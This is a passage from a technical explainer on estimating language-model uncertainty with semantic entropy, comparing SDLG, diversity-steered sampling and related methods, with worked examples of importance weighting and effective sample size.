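| Token | Replacement | Attribution | Substitution | Importance | Average |
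|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | Camus | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| Einstein | Schweitzer | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Albert | Isaac | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| did | proposed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The pair at the bottom has by far the most likely replacement, but "Albert Einstein proposed it" means the same as the first answer, and the other two scores keep the pair last. At the top, Camus ranks above Schweitzer even though the model gives Schweitzer ten times the probability. This can happen because SDLG averages the scores, and the importance scores of unlikely replacements differ by a few hundredths at most, so the other two scores determine the order. If SDLG multiplied the scores, Schweitzer would rank well above Camus. The attribution score also has no natural upper limit, as the example with two-number embeddings shows, so its influence on a plain average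 depends on its scale.

With these scores, three further answers would begin "Albert Camus", "Albert Schweitzer" and "Isaac". All three drop the word "did", because the model generated it to follow "Albert Einstein" and might not generate it after another name. After "Isaac", the model would probably generate "Newton" on its own.

### Why the continuation carries the information

Aichberger and colleagues use the question "Who proposed the theory of relativity?" to show why the model continues freely after the replacement. The first answer is "Albert Einstein did." SDLG replaces "Einstein" with "Schweitzer", and the model has to continue from "Albert Schweitzer".

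A model that is uncertain who proposed the theory might complete the false claim "Albert Schweitzer proposed the theory of relativity." This answer names a different person, so it adds a new meaning cluster and raises the semantic entropy. A model that is certain might instead write "Albert Schweitzer didn't, but Albert Einstein did." This gives the original answer despite the forced name, so the uncertainty score should stay low.

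The software put the word "Schweitzer" in both answers, so the word doesn't show what the model would generate on its own. The evidence comes from the tokens that the model generated afterwards. Aichberger and colleagues compare this to stress testing because SDLG pushes the model toward another meaning, then lets it complete the answer with or without that meaning.

Individual token probabilities would be a poor substitute for this test, because they also reflect word choice, such as "introduced" or "postulated" instead of "proposed".

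The Einstein example is invented for illustration, and it works best when the answer is long enough for the model to correct itself. If the first answer is just "Einstein" and SDLG replaces it with "Schweitzer", the model would most naturally stop there. A confident model and an uncertain one would then produce the same text and differ only in the probability they gave "Schweitzer", which SDLG later uses to weight the answer.

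The uncertainty score may rise even if the model corrects itself after the replaced token. "Albert Schweitzer didn't, but Albert Einstein did" implies "Albert Einstein did", but the shorter answer doesn't imply the longer one because it doesn't mention Schweitzer. A strict two-way entailment test could put the two in separate clusters, although both credit Einstein.

Chance also affects SDLG, because it draws only one continuation for each replacement. Suppose an uncertain model would complete the false claim about Schweitzer 60% of the time. In the other 40% of runs, the continuation would return to Einstein and the model would appear certain. The remaining replacements provide more opportunities to detect the uncertainty.

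### What the method produces in practice

Aichberger and colleagues show outputs for five questions from TruthfulQA. One is about the date the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The first answer was July 4, 1776, which the researchers mark as wrong (Congress adopted the text that day, but most delegates signed it on August 2). SDLG's next five answers changed only the date, to August 2, July 2, July 8, July 9 and September 17. Five ordinary samples all gave July 4, three of them in the same words as the first answer.

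In the answers that begin with a new month, the model supplied the day. After "August" it wrote "2, 1776", the correct date, and after "September" it wrote "17, 1776". Delegates signed the United States Constitution on September 17, 1787, so the model may have completed a familiar date from another document. A continuation can reflect such an association as well as uncertainty about the answer.

Replacing a token does not always change the meaning. When asked whether the American politician Ted Cruz has a secret identity, the model first answered "I have no comment." Two of the five steered answers, "I prefer not to comment" and "I do not have a comment", were paraphrases of this. Others had different meanings, including "Yes" and "I have a secret identity", though one of the ordinary samples was also "Yes".

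SDLG can also find other meanings when the first answer is right. Another question asks what happens in real life if you walk into a wardrobe. The model first answers that you walk into a wardrobe, which the researchers mark as correct. In the steered answers, you walk into another room or a bedroom, nothing happens, or you probably find yourself in Narnia. If all of these counted equally, the score would be high and the correct answer would look doubtful. How much each answer raises the score depends on its weight. The five printed examples are too few to tell how often any of this happens.

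### What SDLG needs in order to run

SDLG needs more access to the language model than counting clusters does. Computing the importance score requires the model's probability for every candidate replacement at every position in the first answer. The software must also be able to make the model continue from a partial answer. A commercial service that returns only text is therefore enough for counting clusters but not for SDLG.

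The entailment model's weights must also be available, because they are needed to compute the gradient. Aichberger and colleagues use DeBERTa, which has a few hundred million parameters, both to compute the gradient and to sort the finished answers into clusters. A model available only through a commercial service, such as the GPT-3.5 that Farquhar and colleagues used to compare sentence-length answers, could be used for the sorting but not for the gradient.

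The two models should also divide text into the same tokens. The replacements come from the language model's vocabulary, but the substitution score uses embeddings from the entailment model, so each replacement needs an embedding there. This was easy in the experiments because the OPT models share a vocabulary with DeBERTa. For other pairs of models, Aichberger and colleagues suggest learning a linear transformation from one set of embeddings to the other, a technique first developed for matching words between languages, but they did not test it. Many newer language models have their own vocabularies, and a word that is one token for the language model may be three for the entailment model, so it has no single embedding to map to.

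Two restrictions reduce the number of pairs. The first is that SDLG replaces only tokens that begin a word. If a vocabulary splits "Schweitzer" into "Schwe" and "itzer", replacing "itzer" would usually produce a word that doesn't exist. "Schwe" can still be used as a replacement, because the model can then generate the rest of the name.

SDLG also ignores any replacement with a probability below 0.001 under the language model. The probabilities at one position sum to 1, so at most 1,000 tokens can pass, and usually far fewer do. Aichberger and colleagues introduced this cutoff to save computation, because such tokens would have a very low importance score anyway. The cutoff also excludes replacements like a much less likely Camus, which could otherwise rank high on the other two scores alone because the ranking uses an average. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9995, all the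 alternatives together have only 0.0005, so none can pass at that position. SDLG then has to replace some other token, such as "The" or "capital", and the model will probably name Canberra again. Excluding the alternatives does little harm in this case, because meanings this rare barely affect the semantic entropy.

The software needs to rank the pairs only once, after generating the first answer. Each continuation depends only on the first answer and its own replacement, so a system with enough memory can generate all the continuations in parallel. A user would then wait about as long as it takes to generate two answers, however many SDLG produces.

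### Limits that the developers acknowledge

Like ordinary semantic entropy, SDLG misses errors that a model makes consistently, and Aichberger and colleagues warn that a model can learn such errors from its training data. If a model had learned that Schweitzer proposed the theory of relativity, it would first answer "Schweitzer". If SDLG then replaced that name with "Einstein", the model might change the answer back to Schweitzer as it continued the text.

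The method also inherits the assumption that every answer belongs to exactly one meaning cluster. Aichberger and colleagues think this may be too strict and suggest that, with only small changes, the method could use graded similarity between answers instead.

The SDLG experiments did not include long outputs such as summaries, partly because judging whether a long text is correct is itself difficult. The longest answers were in TruthfulQA, where a typical answer is one sentence. SDLG would also be harder to apply to longer texts, because a summary may contain a dozen separate claims and a single replacement targets only one. If the replaced token comes early, the model has to rewrite most of the text, and other claims may change along with the targeted one. A late replacement leaves the two texts almost identical, so the entailment model has to detect a single difference in a long passage.

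The main limit on the search is that SDLG looks for meanings that differ from the first answer, without comparing the later answers with each other. Suppose the first answer is "The capital is Canberra". Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" could give "The capital is Sydney", and replacing "The" with "Sydney" could give "Sydney is the capital". Both replacements can rank high because both contradict Canberra, and the ranking doesn't take into account that they lead to the same meaning. SDLG would then use two of its few answers on Sydney and might never reach Melbourne. In the wardrobe example, "another room" and "a bedroom" nearly repeat each other in this way. Aichberger and colleagues expect better results from a method that takes all the earlier answers into account, but it would have to finish each answer before starting the next and so could no longer write them in parallel.

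## Steering each new answer away from earlier ones

Diversity-steered sampling compares each new answer with all the earlier ones, whereas SDLG compares it only with the first. The comparison happens while the language model is still generating the answer. At every token, the method lowers the probability of continuations that lead toward the meaning of an earlier answer.

Park and Cho (2025) presented the method at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*. Both work at the biotechnology company Genentech, and Cho also works at New York University.

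### The rule for choosing a token

Let p be the model's probability for the next token, given the question and the text so far. The method draws from a different distribution q:

log q(token) = log p(token) − λ × max E(text so far + token, earlier answer)

The maximum is over all earlier answers, and the software rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. The number λ sets the strength of the steering, and λ = 0 gives ordinary sampling.

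E is the two-way entailment score. It averages the probability that the new text implies the earlier answer and the probability that the earlier answer implies the new text:

E(a, b) = ½ × [P(a implies b) + P(b implies a)]

Subtracting λE from the logarithm multiplies the probability by e^(−λE). Suppose the model has already answered "The capital is Canberra" and "It's Sydney", and has begun a third answer with "The capital is". The table uses invented numbers and λ = 3.

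| Next token | Model's probability | Highest score with an earlier answer | Multiplier | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.058 | 0.046 | 0.47 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.067 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.861 | 0.043 | 0.43 |

Melbourne's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.43. Canberra is still slightly more likely, because the model preferred it so strongly to begin with.

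Because the rule uses the highest score, one earlier answer can trigger the full penalty. If nine earlier answers named Canberra and one named Sydney, an average over all ten would barely penalise another answer of Sydney. Park and Cho mention the mean and the median as softer alternatives.

Two answers also get a partial score if only one implies the other, so "1 October 1998" and "1998" would score about 0.5. The clustering step would put them in different clusters, but the steering would still make the second one somewhat less likely.

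Clustering compares answers in the context of the question, but steering compares the answers alone, which Park and Cho found sufficient. Steering could therefore produce two answers that have the same meaning in context. In their own example, "I'm not an astronomer" and "You should consult a cosmology textbook" have different meanings on their own. As replies to a question about cosmology, both amount to "I don't know", so the clustering step should merge them.

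### Training the entailment model on unfinished text

An ordinary entailment model is designed to compare two complete texts, but the steering rule has to score an answer before the language model has finished it. Park and Cho solve this by adding a marker meaning "this text breaks off here" to the entailment model's vocabulary and attaching it to every unfinished answer.

They start with a version of DeBERTa that already performs the entailment task and train it further on MNLI, a standard collection of labelled sentence pairs. From each pair they make every truncated version, truncating only one of the two sentences each time. A pair with a ten-token first sentence and a six-token second sentence gives 15 training examples: the complete pair, nine with the first sentence truncated, and five with the second truncated. Every truncated version keeps the original label, so the model learns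 to predict the complete pair's label from a truncated pair.

This training changes only about 0.3% of the entailment model's parameters: the embedding of the new marker, the final classification layer and the layer that feeds it. Accuracy on complete sentences barely changed, going from 90.8% to 91.0%. On the mixture of complete and truncated pairs, accuracy was 73.3%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. These accuracies were measured on MNLI sentences, so they don't show how well the model handles half-finished answers to questions.

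When only one token of a sentence is visible, the entailment model usually gives "entailment" a probability close to one third, as it would if it were guessing among the three labels. Park and Cho take this as evidence that short fragments do not bias the model toward "entailment". A probability near one third also means that steering has little effect at the start of many answers, when the model cannot yet distinguish the candidates. If Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne all scored 0.33, the penalty would be the same for each and would cancel out in the rescaling.

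### How the strength adapts

If λ is too small, the answers repeat each other as they do in ordinary sampling. If it is too large, the text can become incoherent. Park and Cho therefore adjust λ after every token:

new λ = old λ + η × (highest score so far − 0.3)

The "highest score so far" is the score between the text written up to that point and the most similar earlier answer, and η is a small step size. The steering gets stronger when the text resembles an earlier answer and weaker when it does not. The target of 0.3 is close to the score of one third that uninformative text receives. For example, if η were 0.02, a text that scores 0.8 would raise λ by 0.01 at each token.

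Park and Cho start λ at zero. In the runs they plot, it usually climbs steadily over about 30 tokens and reaches roughly 0.15 at most. This is much smaller than the λ of 3 in the worked example. At 0.15, Melbourne's probability would rise only from 0.050 to 0.057.

The adjustment can also come too late for short answers. Once the text reads "The capital is Canberra", its score with the earlier Canberra answer is high and λ begins to rise, but the answer has already named a city. A longer answer leaves more room to change direction, though the higher λ may also make the model ramble.

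The software makes a second adjustment between answers, raising λ for the next answer if the variance of the semantic entropy estimates is above a target and lowering it if the variance is below. With both adjustments, the user doesn't have to tune λ on a separate set of questions. Such tuning would take extra computation, and the questions might not resemble those that users later ask.

### Models that fill in blanks

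Masked diffusion models start with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fill in some of them at each step, not necessarily from left to right. SDLG depends on left-to-right generation, so it doesn't carry over directly to these models.

The same steering rule applies with almost no change. For each blank the model is about to fill, the software inserts a candidate token, leaves the other blanks in place and compares the result with the earlier answers. In Park and Cho's illustration, "___ microwave ___ ___" becomes "Cosmic microwave ___ ___" and then "Cosmic microwave ___ anisotropy". The software applies the penalty at each of these steps.

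The entailment model needs slightly different training here because the missing words can be anywhere. Park and Cho make 20 versions of each MNLI pair, blanking out a random share of the words in one sentence each time. After this training, accuracy was 73.9% on a mixture of complete and blanked pairs, and 91.1% on complete pairs alone, down from 91.2% before. In one example where the correct label was "entailment", the model kept assigning that label a high probability until about two thirds of the words were missing.

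### Eight answers about the Hubble constant

Park and Cho illustrate the results with the prompt "Name one way to measure the Hubble constant". The Hubble constant is the rate at which the universe is expanding. They collected eight ordinary and eight steered answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. The entropies in the last row are estimated by counting these answers, each with equal weight.

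| Content of the answer | Ordinary answers | Steered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cepheid variable stars | 2 | 1 |
| Type Ia supernovae | 6 | 2 |
| Cosmic microwave background | 0 | 1 |
| Nonsensical, according to Park and Cho | 0 | 4 |
| Number of clusters | 2 | 7 |
| Counted semantic entropy | 0.56 | 1.91 |

The ordinary answers cover two methods, both of which use objects of known brightness to measure distances in space. Steering produced an answer with a third valid method, which uses the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. That answer is an unfinished sentence, but the method is recognisable.

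The other four new clusters contain no method. One answer reads only "The expansion", and another reads "Find the word answer (WA). I think. Haha". A third only repeats part of the question. The fourth gives a value for the Hubble constant, which is relevant, but no way to measure it.

Most of the increase in entropy comes from these four answers. Without them, the steered answers would have an entropy of 1.04, so the broken text adds 0.87 and the better coverage of real methods adds 0.48.

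Broken text gets through because the rule penalises only similarity to earlier answers. A nonsensical token is as different from "Canberra" as "Melbourne" is. In the worked example, a nonsensical token with a probability of 0.001 and a score of 0.05 would become nearly nine times as likely, just like "Melbourne". The clustering step then puts the broken answer in its own cluster instead of removing it. Park and Cho rely on reweighting the answers afterwards to limit the influence of text that the model would rarely write without steering.

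They do not give the value of λ used for these eight answers. The strengths they plot elsewhere seem too low to explain "Haha", so this example may have used stronger steering.

LLaDA 8B Instruct, a masked diffusion model, gave a similar result. All eight of its ordinary answers described the same approach, which compares the distances of galaxies with how fast they recede. The eight steered answers fell into six clusters. Three still described supernovae, and one named the cosmic microwave background. Park and Cho mark another three as vague and the last, which mentions a "red complex" and "water resources", as nonsensical. For each model, steering added five clusters, but only one of them contained a new valid method.

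We can't tell from one question how often this happens, but the possibility makes cluster counts hard to interpret. Park and Cho report that on CoQA their method produces more meaning clusters than the alternatives from the same number of answers. Some of those clusters may be broken text, so the higher count alone doesn't show that the method finds more of the meanings that are plausible under the model.

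Even a coherent new meaning does not always indicate an error. The Hubble question has several right answers, and a reliable model could give any of them. Park and Cho contrast these with an invented method, "Tracking the color shift of moonlight reflected off distant asteroids", which would suggest that the model lacks knowledge. Semantic entropy rises in both cases, so a user who sees only the score can't tell whether the model produced several valid methods, an invented one, or nonsense caused by the steering.

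### The cost of checking every token

Steering has to compare each candidate token with each earlier answer. Let M be the cost of one run of the language model, m the cost of one comparison by the entailment model, V the size of the vocabulary and P the number of earlier answers. In the accounting by Park and Cho, the cost per token is roughly

- M + V for ordinary sampling
- M + V × P × m + V for steering over the whole vocabulary
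- M + k × P × m + V for steering over only the k tokens that the language model considers most likely

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and nine earlier answers, checking the whole vocabulary to choose one token takes 450,000 comparisons. Checking only k = 20 tokens takes 180.

Even the version that needs less computation makes 18,000 comparisons for ten answers of 20 tokens each when k = 20, and each comparison runs the entailment model in both directions. Sorting ten finished answers into clusters takes at most 45 comparisons. The running time doesn't grow by the same factor of 400, because the entailment model is far smaller than most language models and can process many pairs at once. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, so twenty answers would need more than four times as many as ten.

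The method also loses most of the speed gained by generating answers in parallel. Ordinary sampling can produce ten answers at the same time, but diversity-steered sampling has to finish each answer before starting the next. Even if the comparisons took no time, ten answers would take about ten times as long as one.

Park and Cho argue that better uncertainty estimates may justify the delay, and suggest that future work could try generating answers in small batches as a compromise. They also mention stopping early once the estimate is stable, but they don't give a procedure.

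### How it differs from SDLG

| | SDLG | Diversity-steered sampling |
|---|---|---|
| What a new answer should differ from | The first answer | Every earlier answer |
| Where the method intervenes | One replaced token | Every token |
| Access to the language model | Token probabilities, and the ability to continue a partial answer | Token probabilities, and the ability to change them before each draw |
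| Access to the entailment model | Gradients and token embeddings | Scores only, after a short training run |
| Order of generation | In parallel after the first answer | One answer at a time |
| Type of language model | Left-to-right only | Left-to-right or masked diffusion |

Neither method works with a commercial service that returns only text. Both methods also do without gradients from the language model, although Park and Cho emphasise this about diversity-steered sampling. The main practical difference is in how they use the entailment model. Diversity-steered sampling turns each candidate into ordinary text before scoring it, which avoids SDLG's difficulty with models that have different vocabularies. SDLG also computes gradients in the entailment model for every question, whereas diversity-steered sampling needs them only once, to train that model on unfinished text.

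The methods also differ in what can be inferred from the text of an answer. With SDLG, a confident model can return to its original answer, but diversity-steered sampling penalises that return. If the model has already answered Canberra, the steering penalises Canberra throughout the new answer. An answer of Melbourne therefore doesn't show by itself that the model was uncertain. Whether the model was uncertain depends on how probable Melbourne was before the steering, which is why the reweighting matters so much for this method.

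### Other methods that seek varied answers

Several other methods try to make a model's answers differ from each other, but their developers tested them for variety or task success, not for whether they improve uncertainty estimates.

*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces SemDiD, the method closest in spirit, which is designed to find several good answers to the same question. It runs several groups of beam search at once and uses embeddings to measure how similar their texts are. The first group always takes the most likely token. At the start, the method steers each of the other groups in a different direction in the embedding space, because short fragments are too similar for pushing them away from each other to be useful. As the texts grow, it instead pushes each group away from the group most similar to it.

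Unlike Park and Cho's rule, SemDiD also discards any candidate whose quality score falls below a set fraction of the lowest score in the first group. The score is based on token probabilities, adjusted because later tokens tend to be more predictable. This cutoff should remove some of the nonsense seen in the Hubble example, though it could also remove a rare but real meaning.

Shi and colleagues measured coverage, the share of questions for which at least one answer is correct. With 25 answers per question, SemDiD improved coverage over the alternatives by between 1.4% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 5.2% on MMLU-Pro+, a harder set covering many subjects. They also used it to generate practice answers for training other models. These results show SemDiD helps when something else can pick out the right answer. An uncertainty estimate also needs the probability of each meaning,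 which beam search does not provide.

Embeddings may also differ in ways that don't matter for estimating uncertainty. Shi and colleagues sorted 100 answers to a maths problem into ten clusters by embedding, and nine of the ten contained at least one correct answer. The clusters mostly separated ways of reasoning, so answers in different clusters often reached the same result. If each cluster counted as a separate meaning, a model that could reach the right number by several methods would look uncertain.

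Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, used a method that takes much less computation because it needs no entailment model and no extra runs of the language model. A masked diffusion model generates several answers side by side, and the software lowers the probability of a token according to how many of the other answers already have that token in the same position. But the penalty depends on matching tokens rather than meanings, so "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra is the capital" can both avoid it. Diverse beam search has a similar problem with paraphrases.

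Helcig and Jaggi tested whether their method makes a majority vote among ten answers more accurate. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the vote was right 80.4% of the time with their method and 77.1% with ordinary sampling. On MATH, which is harder, a version of the method that also uses random sampling raised coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer was right, from 56.8% to 59.9%, but the accuracy of the vote stayed at about 40%.

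*PoolDPP*, the method in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, generates a large pool of complete answers, then selects a small subset whose members are both probable and far apart in embedding space. The researchers tested it on open-ended text, ambiguous database queries and GSM8K, where it increased variety but left the chance of including a correct answer about the same. Selection can't find meanings that are missing from the pool. For uncertainty estimation, discarding the rest of the pool would also lose information about how often each meaning came up.

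A user can also ask for different answers. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, by Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, compares the quality, variety and efficiency of three methods: ordinary sampling, requesting several answers in one reply, and requesting them one at a time while showing the model its earlier answers. Such requests work even with a service that returns only text. But if a model is asked for an answer other than Canberra and Sydney and names Melbourne, it may only be following the instruction, and its reply doesn't show how likely Melbourne was as an answer to the original question.

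## Correcting for the steering, and what the corrected score measures

Steering changes how often each meaning appears. When the software steers a model away from answering "Canberra", the number of answers that name Sydney depends partly on the strength of the steering. The share of steered answers in a meaning cluster therefore no longer estimates that cluster's probability under the model. SDLG and diversity-steered sampling both correct for this by weighting each answer.

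### Why steered answers need weights

Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.80, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.05, so its semantic entropy is 0.61. Steered sampling produces 20 answers, of which 8 name Canberra, 7 Sydney and 5 Melbourne. Estimating the entropy from these counts gives 1.08, nearly 80% too high.

The software draws answers from a distribution called the proposal distribution, written q. An answer's importance weight is p/q, its probability under the model divided by its probability under the proposal distribution. The table assumes that the proportions of the 20 answers match q exactly.

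| City | Probability under the model | Steered answers | Probability under the proposal | Weight of each answer | Total weight | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.80 | 8 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.05 |

The corrected shares match the model's own, so the entropy is 0.61 again. In a real sample the counts vary by chance, and the corrected shares are only close. Real methods also have to compute p and q for each answer, because nobody knows the probability of a whole cluster in advance. The estimate for a cluster c from N answers is

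share of c ≈ (1/N) × Σ p(answer) / q(answer)

where the sum covers the sampled answers in c. On average this gives the right share, because an answer that steering makes five times as common gets a fifth of the weight. It works only if the proposal gives some probability to every answer that the model could produce. No weight can restore an answer that the steering has ruled out.

Uneven weights waste some of the sample. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted answers that would carry about as much information as the weighted ones:

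effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 20² / 33.5, or about 12. If the steering had been so strong that only one of the 20 answers named Canberra, that answer would need a weight of 16, and the effective sample size would fall below 2.

The effective sample size of 12 understates the value of the 20 steered answers because its formula uses only the weights and doesn't account for whether the steering sent the answers where they were most useful. Twenty ordinary answers miss Melbourne 36% of the time, compared with 0.3% for twenty steered ones. By a standard large-sample approximation, the typical random error in the entropy is 0.14 with steering and 0.18 without, so the 20 steered answers estimate the entropy about as accurately as 32 ordinary ones.

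A valid correction therefore gives steadier estimates and misses fewer meanings, but it doesn't make a model look more uncertain than it is. Corrected scores can average higher than scores from a few ordinary answers, but only because the ordinary scores are too low.

### The weight in SDLG

SDLG keeps the start of the first answer, forces one new token and lets the model write the rest. Aichberger and colleagues treat the start and the rest as ordinary generation and the forced token as certain. The proposal probability is then the answer's usual probability with one factor left out:

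q(answer) = p(answer) / p(forced token | tokens before it)

The weight p/q equals the model's own probability for the forced token. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.15 after "The capital is", then "The capital is Sydney" gets a weight of 0.15.

This formula assumes that only the position where SDLG actually made the replacement had any probability of being chosen. Aichberger and colleagues call this "a strong assumption" that needs further investigation. An exact q would add up the probabilities of all the routes to the same answer. For example, SDLG could reach "The capital is Sydney" from the first answer "The capital is Canberra" by replacing the last word, or from "Canberra is the capital" by replacing "Canberra" with "The", if the model then wrote "capital is Sydney".

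The formula also treats the start of each answer as newly written by the model, although SDLG writes one first answer and reuses it for all the others. In the experiments, Aichberger and colleagues generated that first answer with a beam search rather than drawing it at random.

### An exact split of the possible answers

If we treat the first answer as fixed, the product rule for probabilities gives an exact weight. The derivation, included here for comparison, is not from any of the papers.

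1. Every other possible answer agrees with the first answer up to some point and then has a different token. The end marker counts as a token, so this includes answers that stop earlier or run on longer.
2. Sort all the other answers into groups by the position of that first difference and the token found there. The groups do not overlap, and together with the first answer they cover everything the model could write.
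3. The probability of a group is the probability of the shared prefix (the text before the difference) times the probability of the different token after that prefix.
4. When SDLG forces that token and the model continues by ordinary sampling, the result is a random draw from exactly that group.

Each steered answer should therefore get the weight of its group:

weight = p(shared prefix) × p(forced token | shared prefix)

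The first answer counts with its own probability. This weight contains the factor that SDLG uses and also the probability of the prefix.

In an invented example, the first answer is "The capital is Canberra". The model gives "The" a probability of 0.50, "capital" 0.80, "is" 1 and "Canberra" 0.80.

| Replacement | Probability of the prefix | Probability of the forced token | Weight in SDLG | Exact weight |
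|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" becomes "Sydney" | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| "The" becomes "Melbourne" | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

SDLG's weights make Sydney count three times as much as Melbourne, but the exact weights make it count only 1.2 times as much. The prefix affects the relative weights of replacements only when they are at different positions. The effect is largest in long answers, where the probability of the prefix before a late token can be very small. SDLG then gives late replacements too much weight compared with early ones.

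The exact weights also show how much of the model's probability the search has not covered. The first answer has a probability of 0.32, and the two groups add 0.06 and 0.05, so the remaining 0.57 belongs to groups that SDLG has not tried. Much of that may be paraphrases such as "It's Canberra", but answers with different meanings in those groups could have a combined probability of at most 0.57. A single draw from a group is also weak evidence about the other answers in it.

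### From weights to an entropy

The original formula from Kuhn and colleagues, which Aichberger and colleagues reject, gives every cluster equal weight. This error is especially harmful with steering, which is designed to find unlikely meanings, because a rare meaning can raise the score a lot while barely changing the entropy. For the model with shares of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, equal weighting gives 1.71, while the entropy is 0.61. If steering then finds a fourth meaning with a probability of 0.001, the true entropy rises by less than 0.01, but the equally weighted average rises to 3.01.

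Aichberger and colleagues report that weighting each cluster by its share also improves error detection with ordinary sampling. Both the original and the corrected calculation remain in use. LM-Polygraph, a software library for uncertainty estimation, offers the original as "mean" and the corrected one as "direct" (documented in *lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy module*). Two studies that both report semantic entropy may therefore have calculated different quantities.

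Cluster shares can also be estimated by counting the samples in each cluster or by adding up the probabilities of the different strings sampled. Aichberger and colleagues compared the two methods in an artificial case with four possible strings, whose probabilities are 0.15, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. The first two strings form one cluster and the last two form another. Over 200 runs, adding up probabilities was more biased than counting when there were few samples, but its variance fell much faster. The sums are exact once all four strings have appeared, but a language model has far too many possible strings for all of them to appear.

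Adding up the probabilities of distinct answers needs no correction for steering, because a string's probability under the model is the same however the software found it. But the total for each meaning includes only the wordings the software found, so it can be too low for a meaning with many wordings. Aichberger and colleagues used these probabilities in the SDLG experiments "in addition to" importance weighting, but they don't make clear how they combined the two. If they multiplied them, they counted the forced token's probability twice, because it is already a factor in the answer's probability.

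### What the practical score adds to the entropy

The score that Aichberger and colleagues used in practice also differs from semantic entropy because they divide the cluster probabilities by their total when using them as weights, but not inside the logarithm. They report that this improved the results of every method that estimates semantic entropy.

Let T be the total probability of the answers found, and let s be the cluster shares after dividing by T. A line of algebra gives

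score = H(s) − log T

The first term is the usual entropy estimate. The second grows as the answers that were found account for less of the model's probability. In the first example about the capital of Australia, the clusters had total probabilities of 0.56, 0.20 and 0.04, so T was 0.80 and the entropy was 0.75. The practical score would be 0.75 + 0.22 = 0.97.

The score can therefore be high even when every answer agrees. If all the answers name Canberra but their distinct wordings have a total probability of only 0.30, the entropy is zero and the score is 1.20. The missing 0.70 could belong to other cities or to other ways of naming Canberra, and the extra term is the same in either case. The term may well help to detect errors, but it brings back some of the sensitivity to wording that semantic entropy was meant to remove.

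Length normalisation further changes the meaning of the score. Aichberger and colleagues print a length-normalised probability beside each of their sample outputs. For the date of the signing of the Declaration of Independence, the first answer (July 4) has 0.793 and the steered answer with August 2 has 0.656. The values for the first answer and its five steered alternatives add up to 3.7, but the probabilities of six different answers cannot add up to more than 1.

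The two values are close only because length normalisation averages over every token, including the many that the sentences share. If each sentence has 13 tokens, the full probability of the July answer is about 12 times that of the August one. With only these two answers, the entropy would be 0.27 from the full probabilities and 0.69 from the normalised ones. If the normalised values are used to compute the cluster shares, steering can raise the score well above the model's own semantic entropy, because each unlikely answer counts almost as much as a likely one.

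### Weights for a proposal that keeps changing

Diversity-steered sampling changes the probability of every token, so an answer's weight is the product of p/q over all its tokens. In the earlier example with a steering strength of 3, Canberra's probability fell from 0.80 to 0.47 and Melbourne's rose from 0.05 to 0.43, so p/q for that token is 1.7 for Canberra and 0.12 for Melbourne. If the other tokens had the same ratios in both answers, a Canberra answer would count about 15 times as much as a Melbourne answer.

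The q in these ratios has to be the distribution after rescaling, as the conference version of Park and Cho's paper makes explicit. The rescaling factor depends on the text so far and on the earlier answers, so it differs from one answer to the next, and leaving it out would distort the shares.

Park and Cho divide each weight by the total of all the weights, so the cluster shares sum to one. These self-normalised weights introduce a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows, but they usually make the estimate less variable.

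The proposal also changes with each answer. The first answer has no earlier answers to be steered away from, so it comes from the model's own distribution and has a weight of 1. The second is steered away from the first, and the third from both, while the steering strength also changes. The weights remain valid as long as the software fixes each token's proposal before drawing the token and uses that same proposal to compute the weight.

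For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.95 to Canberra and 0.05 to Sydney, which gives an entropy of 0.20. The first answer is Canberra. Steering then makes the two cities equally likely for the second answer.

- If the second answer is Sydney, its weight is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. Sydney's share is 0.1/1.1, and the entropy is 0.30.
- If the second answer is Canberra again, its weight is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Canberra's share is 1, and the entropy is zero.

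The average over the two outcomes is 0.15. With ordinary sampling, the second answer would be Sydney only 5% of the time. Counting would give 0.69 in those cases, so the average would be 0.03, much further from the true 0.20.

Small distortions can compound over a long answer. At a steering strength of 0.15, roughly the highest in the runs that Park and Cho plot, the ratio for a single token must stay between 0.86 and 1.16, but a ratio of 1.05 at each of 30 tokens multiplies to 4.3. One of their automatic adjustments may make this worse. It strengthens the steering when the entropy estimates vary too much, but stronger steering tends to make the weights more uneven, which can increase the variation.

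Park and Cho report that the effective sample size stayed above 40% of the number of answers, or more than six out of 16, which they consider acceptable. This is reassuring about the answers that appeared, but the effective sample size doesn't show whether an important answer is missing. If the 20 steered answers in the first example had been 12 of Sydney and 8 of Melbourne, the effective sample size would have been 18, even though the sample had missed the meaning with 80% of the probability. The average weight is a useful second check because it should be close to 1, and in this case it would be 0.34.

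The faster version of the method scores only the k most likely tokens. The weights remain valid if the software leaves the other tokens unpenalised but still allows them. But if it draws only from the k candidates, an answer that needs any other token can never appear, and the weights cannot correct for its absence.

### A control variate that sums to zero

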